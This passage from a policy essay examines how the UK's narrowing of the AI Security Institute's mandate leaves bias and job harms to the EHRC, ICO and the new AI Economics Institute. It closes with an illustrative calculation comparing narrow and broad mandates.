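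The fund is worth £11 million, more than 20 times as much as the Challenge. It is for checks on "highly capable AI systems" in eight industrial sectors, and its description in the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) doesn't mention bias. Some of the money may still go to bias testing, since a method for checking a bank's AI could include testing whether it treats customers fairly.

A larger problem is that assurance depends on someone choosing to pay for it. An employer may hire an auditor because its investors or insurers insist, but a careless employer may never ask for an audit, and a rejected applicant can't order one.

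### Regulators with powers and little money

Britain's regulators are better candidates to take up these harms than either of the schemes Kyle named. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act, which bans discrimination by employers and service providers whether or not they use AI. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law. Both gave evidence in February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, as recorded in its *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

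Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said her problem in dealing with bias was less a lack of powers than a lack of capacity. Parliament expects the commission to cover all of equality law on £17.1 million a year, about a quarter of AISI's funding. That figure had not changed since 2012, which she said amounted to a 35% cut. The government had promised to discuss regulators' AI needs before its spending review, but she said it had not done so with the EHRC.

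The commission can still win individual cases. It supported an Uber Eats driver who couldn't log in to work because the company's facial recognition software didn't recognise him. Stephenson said that such software was worse at recognising Black faces, and that the driver could not have afforded to go to court alone. But this kind of enforcement begins after someone has lost work, and it depends on that person suspecting the software.

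The ICO is gaining powers that could make up for a shortage of engineers. It will be able to require a company to pay for an independent technical report on its system, and to compel witnesses to answer questions. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

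Neither regulator can stop a company from releasing an AI product. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers that could test systems before they reached the market and withdraw dangerous ones. Such a body would come much closer to meeting the condition for leaving bias out of AISI's mandate.

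A central body would also have to cover every sector, and Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that it might not understand how AI use differs between, say, hospitals and law firms. Supporters of a narrow mandate have much the same worry about AISI. The government's reply was due by 14 November, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

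### The Ada Lovelace Institute's warning

Michael Birtwistle works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how data and AI affect society. When Kyle renamed AISI, Birtwistle said he was "deeply concerned" that ministers had cut bias from its scope. He warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that "a whole range of harms" might go unaddressed, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for them.

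Events have mostly supported him on bias. One of the two schemes Kyle named was about to end, the other is still being set up, and the regulator with the most relevant powers says it can't afford to use them fully. Other bodies work on bias, but none has all the powers, skills and access the condition requires.

It is less clear that narrowing AISI's mandate made matters worse. If the institute had always concentrated on security, as Kyle and Hogarth said, the government withdrew a promise but stopped little testing.

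Regulators have even less power over misinformation. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, told the committee that Ofcom could not act on legal but false content unless it harmed children, and that he knew of no British body that could. Parliament had deliberately left such content out of the Online Safety Act. An AISI study of misinformation might inform a future law, but it would not give anyone the power to act now.

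Some chatbots also fell outside that Act. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that ministers had found this gap and asked Parliament for powers to close it. He had not seen a single analysis of where the gaps in AI regulation were. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, so each could easily assume that another was dealing with a problem.

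### A separate institute for jobs

The UK Treasury and the technology department set up the AI Economics Institute in June 2026 to study how AI affects employment, productivity and growth. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) says it follows AISI's model of mixing civil servants with outside specialists. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, chairs the institute, which has absorbed the technology department's Future of Work Unit.

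The new institute needs different information than AISI does. An economist studying whether AI is replacing junior accountants needs records of hiring and wages, and a way to tell which firms use AI. Testing an unreleased model can suggest which tasks it might take over, but not whether employers will buy it or what they will do with their staff.

More than 20 large companies, including BT and Accenture, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. LinkedIn will supply data on skills and vacancies, and the institute is exploring what it can get from the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics. With these sources, it could compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that did not. The comparison could mislead, because early adopters may already have been growing faster, and companies that volunteer their data may treat their workers better than those that don't.

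The AI Economics Institute has weaker access to the AI developers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed a joint statement promising to share "insights" about the use of AI in Britain, based partly on data they already publish. The statement doesn't mention unreleased models or raw usage records. The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026) lists private data on model use among the gaps the institute will try to fill. The institute also plans to build scenarios of AI's future with AISI and the Bank of England, which would give it some of what AISI learns from early testing.

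In the autumn the institute received another £23 million over three years, or about £7.7 million a year. HM Treasury also announced £10 million a year for work on how AI will change jobs and industry, but didn't explain whether the two sums overlap. Either sum would pay for a serious team of economists.

The institute doesn't make policy, so it can't retrain anyone or change employment law. Those powers belong to government departments. IFOW's *Building government capacity for the future of work* records that the government appointed a Minister for the Future of Work in July 2026. The institute is too new for anyone to judge its research, but the condition is mostly met for jobs. Britain would lose little if AISI dropped its pilot study of productivity.

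### Learning about a model too late

Opponents of a narrow mandate can argue that AISI is often the only British public body to see a model before release. If it doesn't check for bias then, everyone else starts checking after employers have begun using the model, and a three-month audit could come too late for thousands of job applicants.

AISI could pass its findings to other bodies. Narayan told the committee that the institute often speaks to Ofcom, and the planned work with the economics institute would create another channel. But AISI can pass on only what it has looked for, and a team testing a model's hacking ability won't notice how the model ranks CVs.

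A better answer would be for AISI to run other bodies' tests. The EHRC could supply a CV test, AISI could run it on an unreleased model in an afternoon, and the EHRC could interpret the scores, so AISI would need no expert on discrimination. Developers might object because the EHRC can take companies to court, but they might accept the arrangement if AISI held back the scores until release. The EHRC would then have evidence on the day the model came out, and AISI would be less likely to lose access to the next one.

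For many biased systems, early access would make no difference. Stephenson cited an algorithm, used with the police national database, that falsely matched Black women at a rate of up to 9.9%. She also described the tax authority's attempt to find people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, it wrongly identified people who had not left permanently, partly because of faulty travel data. AISI tests advanced general-purpose models and would probably not have examined either system, even if its mandate included bias. Adding bias to the mandate would help with chatbots that rank CVs, but it would not cover much of the automated decision-making that already affects people.

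### Certain harms and uncertain catastrophes

Those families faced questions about their benefits, whereas nobody has yet suffered an AI-assisted pandemic. It can seem perverse for a public institute to concentrate on possible harms while leaving out current ones.

Supporters of a narrow mandate reply that catastrophes are far more severe. A court can compensate a worker who has wrongly lost his job, but it can't undo a mass poisoning, so waiting for clear evidence could be a terrible mistake. They can also argue that nobody else can do the testing. This argument is good when applied to biological and chemical weapons, where tests may require secret information and specialists who are hard to find. It is weaker for cyber risk, since CAISI, METR and the developers all test for it.

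Even if a harm is certain, the institute might not reduce it. AISI might study hiring bias for five years without changing what any employer does. Its work on bioweapons might also make no difference, if developers would have added the same safeguards anyway. A fair comparison requires estimating how much harm the institute would prevent in each case, not only how much harm exists.

### Public trust

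Birtwistle also warned of a "real risk" that inaction on bias would turn the public against AI, citing scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. If he is right, neglecting everyday harms could eventually reduce support for using AI in hospitals or schools, where it might do a lot of good.

The survey evidence for this is thin. The recruitment company Randstad found that more than a quarter of British workers feared losing their jobs to AI within five years, according to *O nouă eră a șomajului în masă*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's summary of a Guardian report. Younger workers were the most worried. But fear for one's job is different from distrust of AI, and the figure doesn't show whether government testing for bias would reassure anyone. Better evidence would come from asking the same people about AI before and after a scandal, and asking whether they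 thought a public body had been checking the systems.

Even if such a survey found a large loss of trust, that would mainly be a reason for some part of the government to deal with bias, since few people are likely to know which office does the testing.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the choice of mandate depends on the chance of catastrophe and on whether another body acts. The inputs are illustrative, not estimates of the real risks.

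Suppose that over ten years:

- an AI catastrophe would be as bad as 10 million deaths;
- a narrow institute would prevent 10% of the risk of catastrophe, and a broad one 9%, because some of its staff would be working on other harms;
- the everyday harms would together be as bad as 10,000 deaths;
- a broad institute would prevent 10% of those harms (1,000 deaths' worth) if nobody else acted, but only 1% (100) if another body was already preventing most of what could be prevented.

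If p is the chance of catastrophe without the institute, the narrow institute's advantage is

p × 10,000,000 × (10% − 9%) = 100,000p.

The broad institute's advantage is 1,000 or 100, depending on whether another body acts.

| Chance of catastrophe | Narrow institute's advantage on catastrophe | Better mandate if nobody else acts | Better mandate if another body acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50 | Broad, by 950 | Broad, by 50 |
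| 0.5% | 500 | Broad, by 500 | Narrow, by 400 |
| 5% | 5,000 | Narrow, by 4,000 | Narrow, by 4,900 |

The narrow mandate is better when the chance of catastrophe is above 1% if nobody else addresses the harms it leaves out, and above 0.1% if another body does. Two people who agree on a probability between those figures could still disagree about the mandate because only one of them trusts another body to address those harms.

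A minister may not know whether the other body will act. With a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the narrow mandate is better if that body is more than about 56% likely to do so. Judging by Britain's record, it seems reasonable to assume that likelihood for jobs but not for bias. An institute could therefore leave out jobs and keep bias, if the two harms were otherwise similar in size.

The result also depends on how much the added work weakens the rest of the institute's work. Based on the earlier estimate from its blog posts, AISI's findings might become only about 7% deeper without its broader work. If protection rises in proportion to depth, the broad institute in the example would prevent about 9.3% of the risk instead of 9%, and the thresholds would rise to about 1.5% and 0.15%.

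If the catastrophe is human extinction, with eight billion deaths instead of 10 million, the narrow mandate becomes better at a chance of about 1 in 80,000, even if nobody else acts on the harms it leaves out. No evidence can distinguish a risk of 1 in 80,000 from one of 1 in a million, so the result depends mostly on what the person doing the calculation already believed.

The example also compares only two mandates, but ministers could keep AISI narrow and pay another body to deal with bias. If the EHRC's budget of £17.1 million reflects a 35% cut, restoring it would cost about £9 million a year. The extra £120 million AISI received in the autumn would cover that for 13 years.
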